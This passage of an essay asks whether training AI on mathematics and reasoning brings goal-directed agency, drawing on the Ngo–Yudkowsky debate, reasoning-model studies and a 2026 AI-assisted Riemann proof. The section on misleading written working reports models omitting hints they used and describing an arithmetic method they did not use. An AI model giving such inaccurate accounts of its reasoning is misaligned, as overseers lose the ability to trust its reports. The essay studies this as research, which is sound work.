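Ngo imagined a species with the general intelligence of chimpanzees that had evolved where intellectual work determined who reproduced, and claimed that it would be better at science than people are. He reasoned similarly that an AI that had only learned to answer questions would find it hard to influence the world, much as chimpanzees find it hard to do science. Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher, objected that predicting the world and influencing it probably have more in common than living among chimpanzees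 and doing science. Her objection is weaker for pure mathematics, because a theorem prover doesn't need to predict anything about the world.

Ngo made a related argument in the comments on the blog post *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, where Raemon (2022) had suggested that most plans likely to cure cancer would involve acquiring resources. Ngo replied that the same argument clearly fails for beating a chess grandmaster and probably fails for proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. People had taken over the world without proving it, which he took as a sign that human intelligence is directed more at building civilisations than at mathematics. Another commenter answered that people may just not have been interested enough. That is a reasonable objection, since far more people have spent their lives pursuing power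 than studying prime numbers.

### Copying from people

A machine could also acquire human traits from human writing. In 2021 some people hoped that a system that only predicted text would be safe. Yudkowsky answered that restricting a system to prediction doesn't help if the text is about agentic reasoning, because the aim is then to get fully general abilities by predicting it. A language model learns from proofs, business plans and politicians' memoirs, so it could pick up both mathematics and ambition even if neither requires the other.

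In the First Proof test of June 2026, three of the four AI systems solved a geometry problem by adapting a proof that the problem's author had already published for a similar one. Abouzaid and colleagues noticed that several of the solutions copied phrases and even labels from the earlier paper without citing it. But on another problem, one system found a correct argument that differed from the human solution and impressed the referees.

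Researchers can rule out copying by training a machine without human proofs. Trieu Trinh and his colleagues did this in 2024 with AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind program for olympiad geometry. They trained its language model from scratch on 100 million computer-generated examples. A separate part of the program deduces everything it can from a diagram. If that doesn't prove the theorem, the language model adds a point or line, what Pólya called an auxiliary element, and the deductions start again. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, about as many as an average gold medallist.

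AlphaGeometry is good evidence that a machine can learn to solve fairly hard problems without learning anything about people or the outside world. It is weaker evidence that the problems require this kind of search, because its designers knew how people do geometry and built that procedure into the program.

### What reinforcement learning keeps

Reasoning models are a different test, because reinforcement learning rewards them for right answers and leaves them fairly free in how they reach those answers. In 2021 Ngo said he would be much less optimistic if language models had needed training in complex environments before they could reason. He expected most of the danger to come from systems rewarded for reaching long-term goals in rich environments, and less from systems rewarded for bounded tasks. The first reasoning models were closer to the bounded kind, since much of their reinforcement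 learning used mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers.

In 2025, DeepSeek reported applying reinforcement learning to its model V3 without first showing it examples of good working. The model's score on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. Its working grew longer, and it began to stop and reconsider its steps. Zichen Liu and his colleagues found that V3 had sometimes done this before the reinforcement learning, so it may have picked up the habit from human text. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that hard problems demand control than it first appeared.

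Kanishk Gandhi and his colleagues investigated where such habits come from with Countdown, a game much like the Game of 24. Suppose a player has to make 52 from 2, 6 and 9. Gandhi's group looked for four habits:

- Verification: checking that 9 × 6 − 2 really is 52.
- Backtracking: giving up on 9 + 6 when it leads nowhere.
- Setting subgoals: aiming for a number close to 52 and then adjusting it.
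- Backward chaining: starting from 52, adding 2 to get 54, and noticing that 54 is 9 × 6.

Researchers gave the same reinforcement learning to two small models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already showed some problem-solving habits, especially verification and backtracking, and Llama showed them much less. When the researchers trained Llama on examples of these habits before the reinforcement learning, it improved about as much as Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked just as well if they showed the habits, while examples that were merely long did not help.

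The models' habits seem to have come from text, and reinforcement learning strengthened them because they led to right answers. This supports the idea that goal-directed search helps solve such problems, at least for models first trained on human text. All four habits apply within a problem, and none requires the model to choose its own problems or act on anything outside the game.

### Comparing models' working with people's

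Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, applied Schoenfeld's categories to R1's working on questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. They labelled all 3,087 sentences in 38 responses by hand. They also added a category for monitoring, which included sentences such as "But wait, hold on."

In the data that Li and colleagues used to test automatic labelling, about 26% of the sentences analysed the problem, 22% carried out a plan, 20% checked a result and 12% restated the question. Planning, exploring and monitoring each made up 6 or 7%. Sentences that carried out a plan often came straight after planning, as one would expect. Li and colleagues saw a strong resemblance to human behaviour, but they didn't record people working on the same SAT questions, which are also easier and more routine than Schoenfeld's problems. A model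 can also write "wait" without changing course, whereas Schoenfeld's mathematician dropped the ideas that weren't helping.

Priyanka Kargupta and her colleagues compared models with people in 2025. They looked for 28 elements of reasoning, such as setting goals and monitoring progress, in more than 170,000 records of models' working and 54 think-aloud records from people. People monitored their own thinking more and used more abstraction, while models more often worked forward one step at a time, especially on loosely defined problems, where a more varied approach was more successful. When the researchers gave models an outline of how successful solutions were organised, performance on complex problems improved by up to 60%. Schoenfeld's trained students had similarly benefited from his reminders. However, the study had only 54 human records, and its models are now more than a year old.

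In 2025, Andrea de Varda and his colleagues compared how long people took to solve problems with how many tokens reasoning models wrote. Within each of seven types of task, models generally wrote more on the problems that took people longer. The types that took people longest also tended to take the models the most tokens. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, and a set of visual puzzles took the most of both.

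This match suggests that the same problems are hard for people and models, but it is weaker evidence about whether they solve them in the same way. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes more steps than multiplying two two-digit numbers, both for a child with a pencil and for a simple computer program. Simon and Newell's warning that the task largely determines behaviour applies here too.

### Why the written working may mislead

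These trace studies rely on what models write, which may not match the computation that produces their answers. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to questions. If a model changed its answer to match a hint, it had presumably used the hint. In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average, and R1 39%.

Another group at Anthropic examined how an earlier Claude model added 36 and 59 without writing out any working. One set of internal features estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the model was asked how it had got 95, its answer described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Ericsson and Simon had warned of a similar problem when people explain their reasons. The model's explanation could also have come from human text, which makes it even less reliable as evidence of how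 the model works.

The words a model writes before its answer may not need to make sense. Subbarao Kambhampati's group trained small models to write out a search before giving a route through a maze. Models trained on mazes paired with search records from other mazes did about as well as models trained on the correct records, and sometimes better.

Long proofs are probably different, because a model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token and so needs its earlier working to get through thousands of dependent steps. That working may then be a fair guide to which lemmas the model tried, but a much poorer guide to why it tried them.

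### Who did what in the 2026 proofs?

AI systems have since proved major theorems. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's model. The proof is about 17 million lines long and written for a computer to check. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that two separate checking programs accepted it without errors.

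Alpöge chose the problem. As a student, he had secretly planned to work on it decades later and had tried to learn every tool that might help. By his own account, he brought together two ideas from a simpler setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the Riemann hypothesis. Claude then went far ahead of him. They needed to control a sum over prime powers up to X with a chain of constructions called theta lifts, and Claude proposed a chain about √X steps long, which Alpöge thought would astonish other mathematicians.

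Within the proof, Claude did a great deal of goal-directed search and chose some of the subgoals. It is hard to say how much Alpöge's guidance mattered. *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), a post on a number theorist's blog, suggests that Alpöge has perhaps been better than anyone else at getting AI to prove new theorems. The blogger couldn't tell how much of this was skill and how much was access to better models and more computing power. The account of the work also comes from Alpöge himself, who took part in it and works for the company that makes Claude.

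People chose the aims and also started the work. Alpöge began the work on the Riemann hypothesis, and in First Proof the organisers' script started each run.

The systems did show some persistence. Someone typing one line a second without stopping would need more than six months to enter the proof's 17 million lines. But many runs of a model can share such a job, so we can't tell from the proof's length how long any single run kept to its aim. In First Proof, three of the four systems were programs that academic teams had written around publicly available models. These programs organised the models' work for up to 24 hours, a bit like the outer framework Yudkowsky had described.

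The proofs required hardly any ability to act on the outside world. First Proof's systems ran in isolated containers, from which they could call models and fetch papers. Alpöge asked the head of Anthropic about announcing the Riemann proof and then announced it himself. Claude can still act on the outside world, since people also use it as an agent that operates software and websites.

### Why both sides can still claim the evidence

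In his 2021 write-up, Ngo predicted that AI would surpass people at proving theorems while it was still far from fully general, and he thought Yudkowsky disagreed. Yudkowsky commented that he was "pretty fine with something proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends", but he was much less comfortable with an AI designing molecular machines. He had already conceded that a superhuman theorem prover might not be agentic. Both men had therefore allowed for the proof.

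It isn't a clean example of what Yudkowsky conceded, though, because he had in mind a specialist that relied on a vast number of shallow patterns, and Claude is a general model that also writes software and answers questions about people. Ngo could argue that a system with deep mathematical ability worked on the problem it was given without interfering with anything else, while Yudkowsky could point out that the most impressive mathematics came from a general system, as he would expect if the same abilities serve many purposes. But Claude's training covered many subjects besides mathematics, so its other abilities needn't have come from learning to prove theorems.

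Yudkowsky did not find the result reassuring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him comparing the proof to a company's announcement that it had made a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which isn't weapons-grade yet but might soon be after more of the same process. He expected the methods behind the proof to work for anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at building AI.

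If engineers can use the same training methods for mathematics and AI research, they can produce both abilities by training for both. The claim about handaxes was different, because it concerned what a system could gain from mathematics alone.

Maggie Huan and her colleagues came closer to testing the handaxe claim in 2025. They compared more than 20 reasoning models and found that most that did well at mathematics had not improved much in other areas. They then trained Qwen3-14B further on mathematics alone. Reinforcement learning also improved its results on other kinds of task, while training it to imitate worked solutions often made those results worse.

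The reinforcement learning result gives Yudkowsky some support, and it is better evidence of transfer than most of the human training studies found. But like the students in those studies, the model already had general abilities, so the extra mathematics may only have taught it to use those abilities more carefully. AlphaGeometry started without them, and it can only do geometry.
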